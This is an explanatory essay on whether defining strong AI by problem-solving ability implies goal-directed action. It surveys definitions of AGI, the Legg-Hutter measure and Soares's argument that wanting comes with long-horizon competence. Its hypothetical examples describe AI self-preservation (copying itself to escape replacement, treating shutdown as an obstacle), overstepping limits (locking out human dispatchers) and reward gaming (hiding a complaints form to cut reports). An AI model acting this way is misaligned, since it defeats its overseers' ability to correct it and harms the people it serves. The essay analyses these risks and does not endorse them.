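# Whether defining strong AI as problem-solving capability implies goal-directed action in the world

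## The question and the terms it needs

Strong AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a computer system that can solve at least the range of problems people can solve. This definition describes an ability and leaves open whether such a system would also pursue goals in the world, particularly goals nobody gave it. Arguments about the dangers of AI often rest on inferring such behavior from the ability. Whether that inference is valid depends a good deal on the meanings of "solve", "goal" and "strong AI".

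Suppose a bus company runs 400 buses and wants to cover the same timetable with fewer. With several depots and drivers who need breaks, this is hard because there are astronomically many ways to combine trips into a day's work for each bus. The company gives the task to three AI systems. The first prints a number, 362. The second prints a full schedule that covers every trip with 362 buses. The third has access to the dispatch software. It draws up the schedule, sends it to the depots and messages the drivers, and when a bus breaks down, it reassigns the others so that every trip still runs.

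Which of the three systems solved the problem depends on what the problem was. If it was to find the smallest number of buses that would do, all three solved it, assuming 362 is right. If the company wanted a schedule it could use, the system that gave only the number did not solve it, although it may well have built such a schedule to find the number. If the problem was that too many buses were on the road, only the dispatching system has solved it, because a printed schedule takes no buses off the road until someone at the company carries it out.

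It is harder to say whether each system acted toward an end. The dispatching system did in one ordinary sense, because when something got in the way, it found another way to reach the same result. The system that printed 362 then stopped, and it would do nothing more if the number were wrong or the company ignored it. The plan is an awkward case because every line of it serves an end, but the people at the depots are the ones who pursue it. A program that finds 362 by trying millions of schedules and keeping the best is steering toward something while it computes, even if its only output is a number. People disagree about whether this internal search should count as acting toward an end.

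The three systems could even share the same core software. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) distinguish a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text, from an LLM agent, which is an LLM inside a "scaffold". The scaffold is software that feeds the model emails, files and other information, and turns its output into commands that computers execute. If asked whether it would copy itself to escape replacement, the bare model can only print a yes or a no, but an agent with access to the file system could make the copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the printed answer does not reliably show what the agent would do, though they call their evidence preliminary. The bus company could therefore buy one model and get any of the three systems, depending on what it connects the model to.

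### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" with a different meaning. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) used it for the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", with understanding and other mental states. Weak AI was the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses an English rulebook to match Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand them. So for Searle, strong AI could be false even if a computer performed perfectly.

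The later sense of strong AI concerns performance and doesn't require a mind. Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) used the phrase to mean "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence" when it reported the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that hardware for strong AI would exist by 2020. In that sense, a Chinese room with a good enough rulebook would qualify, regardless of what the person inside understood. This sense, rather than Searle's, is the relevant one for a question about problem solving.

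In early 2025, Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* found limited agreement on what AGI means. Only some definitions include autonomy.

### Problems

The notion of a problem has changed much less. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave the field its name, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and colleagues called a problem well-defined if one can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Newell and Simon said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator, a process that produces candidates. Solving the problem then means generating a candidate that passes the test.

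Chess shows that being able to test a solution is not enough to find one. Checking for checkmate is easy, but Newell and Simon knew of no generator, in man or machine, that produces only winning moves. A machine could in principle try everything, but in his 1960 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky estimated that such a search would involve about 10^40 move choices for checkers and 10^120 for chess. He reckoned that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess this way. For a machine with limited resources, intelligence lies in finding something that passes the test without trying everything.

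Newell and Simon's solutions are structures of symbols, like the number 362 or the printed schedule. The idea can easily be extended to physical outcomes, such as buses running on a road. A problem is then a task with a test that distinguishes solutions from non-solutions, and the test may apply to an answer, a plan or a changed state of the world. This extension matters because a system can meet a test on the state of the world only if it, or somebody else, acts in the world.

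Some tasks have no pass mark. Given the task "Use as few buses as possible", one can rank two schedules but has no rule for when to stop, whereas "Cover the timetable with 362 buses" is complete once a schedule does that. Minsky wrote that with only a way of comparing attempts, "No goal is defined", and the most one can ask of a machine is to do its best within a time limit.

### Agents and goals

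An agent, in the thin sense used here, is a system that chooses actions affecting its surroundings in response to what it observes. Many writers define the word more narrowly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares seven leading definitions and finds goals or goal-directed behaviour in all of them. Adopting such a definition would settle in advance that all agents have goals, which is a good reason to start with the thinner one. A thermostat and the dispatching system are both agents in the thin sense.

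A system's behaviour is goal-directed if the system reaches the same outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. A ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, but a strip of card in its path will stop it, whereas a rat will usually go around an obstacle.

Psychologists have a sharper test, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) traces to work by Dickinson in 1985. A rat learns the way through a maze to water, and the experimenters move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take that as evidence that it had a goal and was using what it knew about the maze to get there. If it keeps running the old route, it was acting from habit. *The syntax and semantics of goals* adds that goals combine, so that "run the Boston marathon" and "avoid injury" make a single goal that calls for different behaviour from either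 alone. The bus company's goal also combines two aims, using fewer buses and covering every trip, and a system that pursued only one of them would behave quite differently.

The philosopher Matthew Tugby (2024), in a book on teleology, the study of purposes in nature, suggests that people, house plants and thermostats are all arguably goal-directed systems. Searle, by contrast, wrote that people say an automatic door "knows when to open" because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that nothing follows about the door itself. The behavioural definition covers thermostats, as minimal cases, whether or not they have an inner life. Researchers measure goal-directedness by looking at either behaviour or internal mechanisms, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with both approaches.

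Goals also differ in where they come from and how long they last. An *assigned goal* is an end that the prompt, the task or the context supplies, and it lasts only as long as the task. The dispatching system's goal, for example, ends when the company closes the job. A *lasting goal* is one the system pursues across contexts. An assistant would have a lasting goal if it scheduled buses for one customer, booked hotels for another and repaired a website for a third, and each time nudged the customer toward buying more of its maker's services. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most current systems respond to prompts "without maintaining stable goals across interactions", and those that do have a long-term objective are prone to drift away from it. Such systems can still pursue a series of assigned goals.

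An *unintended end* is an outcome the system works toward that the people who set the task did not want. It may be a final aim or a step on the way. Quietly cancelling the emptiest late-night trips to get down to 362 buses would be an unintended end of the dispatching system, and so would locking the human dispatchers out of the software because they keep adding buses. An arithmetic error that leaves passengers standing in the rain would not be one, because the system wasn't working toward that outcome, even though the company didn't want it either.

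### What a system can do and what it tends to do

An AI system's *capabilities* are what it would usually succeed at if it tried, while its *dispositions*, which researchers often call propensities, are what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. Dispositions can arise without anyone designing them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with the model's intended use.

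The two also behave differently when one tries to measure them, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show with some simple mathematics. The standard model of a test gives the chance of success as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

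P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A reckless system goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, though either could be able to calculate these averages.

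In tests on six families of models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. This is evidence that the distinction between the two is real, but it also shows that propensities affect performance. They describe a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender, and so keeps producing worse rosters than it could. Saying that a system "can solve" a problem is therefore a claim about what it would do if its other tendencies didn't interfere.

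*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, reports that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. Among the models it tested under pressure, the more capable ones were not reliably safer. This finding can't settle whether a system could be very good at solving problems without pursuing any goals.

### Two theses about final goals

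Two claims associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom come up often in this debate. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent system might care most about making buses run on time, or about painting every bus green, and its intelligence would not lead it to give up that goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same intermediate steps help achieve many different final goals. A system with either bus goal would be more likely to achieve it with more money and more control over the depots, and less likely if somebody switched it off.

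Neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence implies that a strong AI would have a final goal. Orthogonality concerns which goals an intelligent system could have, and instrumental convergence concerns what a system with goals would have reason to do.

*the fantasies around basic ai drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, disputes even that much, in an earlier version of the idea by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It argues that a chess program searches among chess moves, and getting a faster computer is not a chess move, so a program that stepped outside its search space to win would be impossible by definition. It is less clear how far this applies to a system whose moves include sending messages and logging into other computers. Strikingly, the post rules out such behaviour using the same definition that other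 people think makes strong AI dangerous.

### Three questions and three positions

People often run these questions together:

1. What does the definition contain? If strong AI is a system that can solve the problems people can, has one already mentioned acting, or having ends?
2. Does danger follow from it? "Strong AI would be dangerous" might be true, or nearly true, because of what the words mean. Or it might need further premises about the system's goals, what it has access to and who is using it.
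3. Can one have the solving without the pursuing? Whatever the words mean, could somebody build a system that solves very hard problems and has no tendency to work toward ends nobody intended?

Three questions need separate answers: whether the definition of strong AI includes action, whether systems that meet the definition act, and whether they are dangerous. The definition could leave out action even if every system that meets it acts, for engineering reasons that may or may not be permanent. Similarly, the definition of a lamp doesn't include heat, but for most of history every lamp was hot, until engineers built lamps that barely warm up. Even if the definition of strong AI did include action, the systems wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, because their goals could be harmless.

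There are three main positions. The first is that solving hard problems is already pursuing ends. Minsky expressed this idea in 1960, when he wrote that he found it difficult to imagine solving problems "without thoughts of purposes". The second is that problem-solving ability and the pursuit of ends are separate properties, so a system could be very good at solving problems and have little or no tendency to pursue anything. The third is that the two are separable in principle but occur together in practice, because people who want results build systems that act to get them.

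## What definitions of strong AI say about action

Researchers' definitions of intelligence, strong AI and AGI differ on whether a system has to do anything besides give answers. One way to compare them is to ask whether an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, could meet each one. The bus company's system that printed 362 and the one that printed a schedule were both narrow oracles. A much better oracle would answer any question a person could answer, in any field, and then do nothing until somebody asked the next one.

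Such an oracle could still have large effects, because people act on answers. If a dispatcher asked it what to do every time a bus broke down and followed its answers exactly, the buses would run about as well as under the dispatching system. But the dispatcher and the oracle would be running them together. It is harder to say which definitions the oracle could meet without a helper like the dispatcher.

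### Solving problems and achieving goals

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described in a 1959 report for the RAND Corporation, was one of the first attempts at a program that could solve problems in general. Its main method was *means-ends analysis*. The program starts with a current state, a goal state and a set of operators, which are the moves it may make. It finds a difference between the current state and the goal, and picks an operator that tends to reduce differences of that kind. If it can't apply the operator yet, it sets a subgoal of reaching a state where it can, and repeats the same steps for that subgoal.

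Suppose a bus is at the north depot and should be at the south depot. This is a difference in location, which driving reduces. Driving requires a driver, and this bus has none, so the program makes finding one a subgoal. The nearest free driver is at the central depot, which is another difference in location, and the program continues in this way until it has met every step's requirements.

GPS worked on logic exercises and puzzles. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. GPS solved the puzzle by working through a stack of subgoals and finding means to achieve each one, but it was still an oracle because it only produced a list of crossings.

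By 1976 Newell and Simon were making a stronger claim, that a physical symbol system (roughly, a computer) has the means for "general intelligent action". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) places this phrase at the start of a long tradition of building agents that reason with symbols. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes Newell and Simon's explanation of the phrase, that "behavior appropriate to the ends of the system" can occur in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. An oracle would do badly by this standard because it only answers questions, and in most real situations nobody asks it one.

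*Universal Intelligence* includes a survey of definitions of intelligence, two of them by founders of the field. Marvin Minsky defined it in 1985 as "the ability to solve hard problems". An oracle meets that definition unless some of the hard problems are solved only when the world has changed, such as getting 38 buses off the road. John McCarthy defined intelligence in 2004 as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

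McCarthy's definition mentions both goals and the world, so it seems much harder for an oracle to meet, but it requires only the computational part of achieving those goals. One could say that working out the schedule is the computational part of covering a bus timetable and that driving is the rest, in which case a good enough oracle qualifies. This argument is less convincing when conditions change quickly. Part of the computation in running buses is noticing that one has broken down and working out what else that affects, and a system that waits for questions leaves the noticing to someone else.

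Psychologists had already divided in a similar way over how to define human intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote W. V. Bingham, who defined it as the ability "to solve new problems", and David Wechsler, the designer of a widely used IQ test, whose definition includes the ability "to act purposefully".

Some people prefer a problem-solving definition because it doesn't imply any effect on the world. In an online forum discussion about whether to call advanced AI a "powerful optimization process", one commenter objected that the phrase implies a strong effect on the environment. The commenter instead defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems, meaning to choose a course of action from an enormous number of possibilities, according to some criterion, when there is no obvious quick method. One of their examples was a program that improves a simulated aircraft wing by running a simulator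 over and over, without changing any real wing.

Another example was two agents with the same goals, including disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. The more intelligent agent searches through more options and finds ways to disturb them less, so it has the smaller effect. This is a good argument against judging intelligence by the size of its effects, as is the commenter's point that a thermostat with a powerful heater has big effects. The agent example is a weaker argument for separating intelligence from goals, because both agents have goals and the commenter's own definition is about choosing a course of action.

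### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) described the lack of a clear definition of intelligence as a fundamental problem in strong AI. They wanted to put Legg and Hutter's definition to use, which treats intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, or without any desire to use its intelligence on its surroundings. They still defined intelligence in terms of goals, because nobody could observe this abstract kind and it would make no practical difference. That choice about what to measure gives no reason to think that intelligence without an objective is impossible.

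To make the definition mathematical, they have an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action, the environment sends the next observation and reward, and so on. Legg and Hutter use reward because one can't explain a goal in words to every agent. People train dogs with treats for the same reason. An agent's score is then

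Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which is a rule for producing the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
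- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it is between 0 and 1.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments contribute most to the score. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

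Breadth counts heavily in this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, scores very low because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the learner repeats whichever action has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it outscores Deep Blue because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

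To see how the measure treats an oracle, suppose there were only two environments. In one, the agent answers questions, and K = 3. In the other it has to carry out a task in several steps, and K = 5. The weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125. An oracle answers every question perfectly but gets nowhere with the task, while an agent that can do both gets 0.9 on each:

Oracle: 0.125 × 1 + 0.03125 × 0 = 0.125

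Agent: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.9 ≈ 0.141

The agent ranks higher even though it is worse at answering questions. It would still rank higher with any score above 0.8 on both.

These values of K are invented, and the result depends on them. If the multi-step task had K = 10, its weight would be about 0.001, the agent would get only about 0.113, and the oracle would win. Nobody can look up the true values, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends somewhat on the programming language used to write the descriptions.

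*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight those environments. So acting always earns some credit under the measure, but how much is partly a matter of convention.

The oracle's zero on the multi-step task is also an assumption. Formally, an answer is an action, since an action is any symbol that the agent sends to the environment. Question answering is special because the answer doesn't affect what comes next. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A right guess wins the coins, but no guess changes the next toss.

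Another example is a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom for a tiny reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and receives sixteen times the reward it would have received for resting that turn. An agent that always chooses the largest immediate reward never leaves the bottom. A knowledgeable oracle could recommend climbing, but someone would have to ask it and act on its answer.

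Legg and Hutter rejected a definition that an oracle could meet. The C-Test, which uses mathematics related to theirs, consists of puzzles like those in IQ tests, such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j. Their main criticism is that the C-Test is static, in that nothing the test-taker does affects the environment. Against a similar proposal, they argued that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". That may well be true of success, but the oracle's defenders would dispute that it is true of intelligence.

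In Legg and Hutter's measure, the environment determines what earns a reward, so the same agent would try to win at chess in one environment and to keep buses on time in another. Legg and Hutter say that, in a narrow sense, the agent has one fixed goal, to get as much reward as possible. But they deliberately put the reward outside the agent, because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

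A high score therefore shows that a system is skilled at pursuing goals the environment supplies, but not that it has a goal of its own. The score does show slightly more than capability, because V is the reward the agent would actually get, and a very capable system that did not try would score badly. In the terms of the previous section, a high scorer has a disposition to pursue whatever the environment rewards. This disposition is quite different from a lasting goal, such as selling more of its maker's services no matter what task it has.

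The score also doesn't depend on how the system works inside. Legg and Hutter consider a machine that looks up every reply in an impossibly large table, and they would call it intelligent if it performed well enough. It would be odd to say that a lookup table wants anything, so anyone who thinks a system with high universal intelligence must have wants needs a further argument.

### Definitions of AGI

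Companies have tended to define AGI by the work it could do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). An oracle, a system that only answers questions, is not highly autonomous, so it doesn't count as AGI under this definition, however good its answers are.

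Without the words "highly autonomous", it would be less clear whether the definition requires action. An oracle could do much of the work of a tax adviser, but it couldn't drive a bus. *Unsocial Intelligence* describes several similar tests. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggested giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn that into $1,000,000 within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted a machine that could go into an average American home and make coffee, whereas an oracle could only explain how to make it.

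"Autonomous" has at least two meanings here. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* uses "autonomy" to mean the capacity to act without external direction or control, mainly in the sense of working without step-by-step guidance. A system can be autonomous in this way and still pursue an assigned goal, as the dispatching system does. OpenAI's more recent definition of agents, which Lassiter and Bent quote, explicitly combines this autonomy with an assigned goal, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".

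The stronger meaning is that the system sets its own goals. A 2022 definition by Roli and colleagues requires a truly general AI to "identify and refine its goals autonomously, without human intervention". The charter's wording doesn't require this.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checks if leading definitions state clearly whether autonomous goal-setting is required, excluded or a matter of degree. It gives the charter only a middling mark, on the grounds that the charter's position on autonomy is implicit. This is strange, because the charter's definition begins with the words "highly autonomous", although it doesn't specify who sets the goals.

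According to Aguilera Briones, definitions that don't mention autonomy don't make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. One popular definition of this kind counts a system as an AGI if it beats most people at most mental tasks. Under that definition, two people could agree on everything an oracle can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

Google DeepMind has used wording much closer to Minsky's. In 2022 it described its long-term aim as developing "more general and capable problem-solving systems", which it equated with AGI. DeepMind's paper "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) bases a system's level on its *performance*, or how well it does a task compared with humans, and its *generality*, or the range of tasks it can do to a given standard. The paper also defines levels of autonomy, but it treats autonomy as something people decide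 on, along with considering the risks, when they deploy a system.

Under this scheme, a company could use a system with a very high level of AGI only to answer questions, without making it any less capable. The scheme also leaves out physical tasks, which makes it easier for a system that only answers questions to qualify as AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the paper gives no reason for leaving them out, since physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones.

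*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further in defining AGI by cognition. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least the equal of a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It draws on a century of research on human intelligence tests to divide cognition into ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and speed, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which the paper treats as perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

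An oracle with a good memory could get nearly full marks under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The paper includes planning but defines it as "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal", which doesn't require carrying out the sequence. Some minor tests do require action, such as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, or carrying out a memorised procedure on hearing its name. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors".

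The paper also gives separate names to the kinds of AI that must act. *Self-Sustaining AI* can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence". *Recursive AI* can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. *Replacement AI* does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. According to the paper, strategically important kinds of AI such as these could arrive before or after AGI. One of its 33 authors, Steve Omohundro, put forward the early version of instrumental convergence, so evidently one can worry about AI systems seeking resources without making that part of the definition of AGI.

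*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, combines several of these ideas. It describes an AGI as "roughly as intelligent as a single human", and more concretely as a system that reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks. An oracle could plausibly meet that standard, depending on the tasks.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must meet a much higher bar. It has "superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity" and outperforms large groups of experts. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. An oracle might do this by printing the structure of a molecule if the problem is to find a new antibiotic, but printing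 an answer won't be enough if the problem is to build and run a hospital.

Genewein and colleagues also consider defining ASI as a system that performs as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping. They decide against this definition, partly because it sets the bar even higher. Most oracles would fail to meet it, because they would perform much better with helpers who could carry out their instructions.

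Universal AI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is at the far end of their scale. They say they don't use the score literally, and suggest that one could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. This would change the balance between answering and acting again, because people want many questions answered but also want practical things done, such as running buses.

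Definitions vary so much that generalising from a few is risky. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, reviews five and concludes that an AGI needs *agency*, the ability to act on its environment, as well as generality. The conclusion isn't surprising, because four of the five explicitly mention goals and the fifth is about maximising reward. Minsky's definition is not among them. Calderonio also points to AI systems taking the bar exam as a sign that people think intelligence shows itself through agency. But a written exam only requires a system to answer questions, which an oracle would do very well.

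The table below sorts the definitions by what a system has to do to meet them. A few are borderline, especially McCarthy's. Only Roli and colleagues' definition requires a system to come up with its own goals, and none requires it to pursue ends its users don't want.

| Type | Definition | What a system needs | Could an oracle meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | General Problem Solver | A list of moves from the start to the goal | Yes |
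| Answers | Minsky | The ability to solve hard problems | Yes, unless a problem requires changing the world |
| Answers | Morris and colleagues | Performance and generality, with autonomy rated separately | Largely |
| Answers | Hendrycks and colleagues | The cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | Almost entirely |
| Answers | Genewein and colleagues, AGI | The human median on most cognitive tasks | Probably |
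| Achieving goals | Newell and Simon, 1976 | Behaviour that suits the system's ends in real situations | No |
| Achieving goals | McCarthy | The computational part of achieving goals in the world | Arguably |
| Achieving goals | Legg and Hutter | High expected reward across many environments | It gets a score, but loses marks wherever it must act |
| Achieving goals | Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Superhuman ability in virtually all human activities | Doubtful |
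| Autonomy | OpenAI's charter | High autonomy and better work than humans in most of the economy | No |
| Autonomy | Roli and colleagues | The ability to find and refine its own goals | No |

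## The case that solving hard problems is already goal-directed

In principle, an oracle could meet several of these definitions. But some researchers expect any system that can solve hard enough problems to pursue goals, because pursuing goals is a large part of how anyone solves such problems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued for this in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*.

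Some people had noticed that large language models didn't seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the AI systems of 2023 were also bad at long-horizon tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, which need many dependent steps and recovery from surprises. He thought the lack of wanting and the lack of ability were "more-or-less the same fact", so a system that became good at such tasks would come to want things too.

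### Obstacles and wanting

Soares uses "wanting" to mean only goal-directed behaviour, in the sense of reaching the same outcome despite obstacles. He illustrates this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals, however it worked inside.

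The argument has four steps:

1. The world keeps producing obstacles that nobody foresaw, and a longer task runs into more of them.
2. A system that drifts toward a new target at every obstacle will rarely reach the one it started with. To succeed, it has to get past each obstacle and then aim at the original target again.
3. Aiming at the same target again and again, despite obstacles, is what wanting means in the behavioural sense.
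4. So a system that reliably succeeds at long-horizon tasks wants things, and its success and its wanting are one fact under two descriptions.

The longer a task is, the more reliably a system must recover from obstacles to finish it. Suppose a task involves 50 obstacles, and the system has the same chance of getting back on course after each one. If that chance is 90%, the system gets past all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). If it is 99%, the system succeeds about 60% of the time. Any system that usually finishes such tasks must therefore be very good at returning to its target.

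Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and Soares thinks chess programs already have some of it. A good program wins however its opponent moves, so it steers the board toward checkmate from a huge number of positions. One commenter on the post objected that the program does nothing to stop you from flipping over the board or refusing to make its moves. The commenter argued that the program plans well but doesn't want to win.

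Both descriptions are accurate, because "despite obstacles" always means some range of obstacles. A chess program can overcome any legal move but no other obstacle. How much wanting a task requires therefore depends on what can go wrong. If the task is to keep 362 buses running for a year, the obstacles include snow, strikes, roadworks and a software update that deletes the driver roster. Nobody could list them all in advance, so a system that coped with them by itself would need a general skill at overcoming obstacles. Soares calls such a system a "robust generalist wrench-remover", where a wrench is anything that disrupts a plan.

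In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Soares argued that for many hard problems, a system couldn't avoid this by working out a complete plan in advance and then stopping, because the plan would be far too big. A full plan for a research project would have to cover what to do after every possible series of results. If there are 20 experiments with three possible outcomes each, there are 3^20 such series, or about 3.5 billion. Only one will happen, so nearly all of that planning would be wasted. It takes much less work to include in the plan a reasoner that looks at the actual results and decides what to do next.

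If people ask an oracle for a plan of this kind, Soares expects one of four outcomes. The oracle might find no plan, or run out of time and memory. It might return a plan that involves running a reasoner. Or it might request new observations during the work and give one action at a time, without people understanding the reasons for each. The oracle is useless in the first two cases. In the other two, he says, people have to worry about whatever is doing the reasoning while the work goes on, and the word "oracle" only makes them feel safer than they are.

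A commenter on the 2023 post was less worried about an AI that gives out one action at a time. Whenever something changed, people could ask which action would now be best for reaching X. The commenter imagined a company that wants an AI to achieve something over six months. The company trains the AI on ratings from a human reviewer, who looks at one hour of its work at a time and rates how well that hour seems to serve the objective. Such an AI might learn to produce work that reviewers like without aiming at anything six months away, though the commenter admitted that it might also be less efficient.

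This reply exposes a gap in the fourth step of Soares's argument. A long task needs something that keeps returning to the target, but this need not be the AI. The bus company's dispatching software does this itself, but when a human dispatcher relies on an oracle's answers, the dispatcher does it. The dispatcher and the oracle together want, in the behavioural sense, to keep the buses on time, but it doesn't follow that the oracle alone does.

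Soares says that the link between success and wanting seems "almost tautological" to him. It nearly is for the whole system of people and machines, but for the AI within that system it is a factual claim. Soares words the claim more carefully in places. In his title he says only that ability "correlates" with wanting, and he writes that one without the other would be a contradiction "or at least an extreme surprise".

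### What the system would want

So far the argument implies only that a capable system would have some target, which could be an assigned goal. Soares separately claims that the target need not be the one developers trained the system to pursue, or the one users ask for. He admits that he gives even less argument for this claim. He expects the target to be "a tangled web of correlates", meaning aims that went along with success during training.

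Suppose the bus company trains its dispatching system by rewarding it whenever passengers report few delays. The system's goal might become punctual buses, but it might instead become few reports. During training, both goals lead to the same behavior, because the only way to get fewer reports is to run the buses on time. Once the system gains control of the website, a system with the second goal could instead reduce reports by making the complaints form hard to find.

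Which of these the system would learn is an empirical question about training, and the answer may differ between training methods. The meanings of "solve" and "want" don't settle it. Most of the danger depends on the answer. Skill at overcoming obstacles helps users if the system pursues what they want, including their ability to correct it, but works against them if the system has some other target. When people try to shut down a system of the second kind, Soares writes, "that's just another obstacle, and you're just another wrench."

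A system with the right goal can still be unsafe. A dispatching system that locked out the human dispatchers because it treated them as an obstacle would still be pursuing the goal the company assigned.

Soares uses human evolution as evidence that targets can go astray. Natural selection favoured early humans who passed on more of their genes. Through this process, humans came to want things such as good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which in their environment led to more descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had wanted other things all along.

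The analogy shows that a process can select hard for one thing and produce capable creatures that want something else. But it is a single case, and AI developers use a different process. In a September 2021 online debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published, the more optimistic AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that our ancestors couldn't understand the concept of genetic fitness, so it makes sense that evolution didn't give them that goal directly. An AI system might well understand the goal its developers intend. Yudkowsky replied that optimising very hard for one thing still tends to produce things that correlate with it in context. He granted that evolution and neural network training work quite differently, so it is hard to say how much weight to give the human example.

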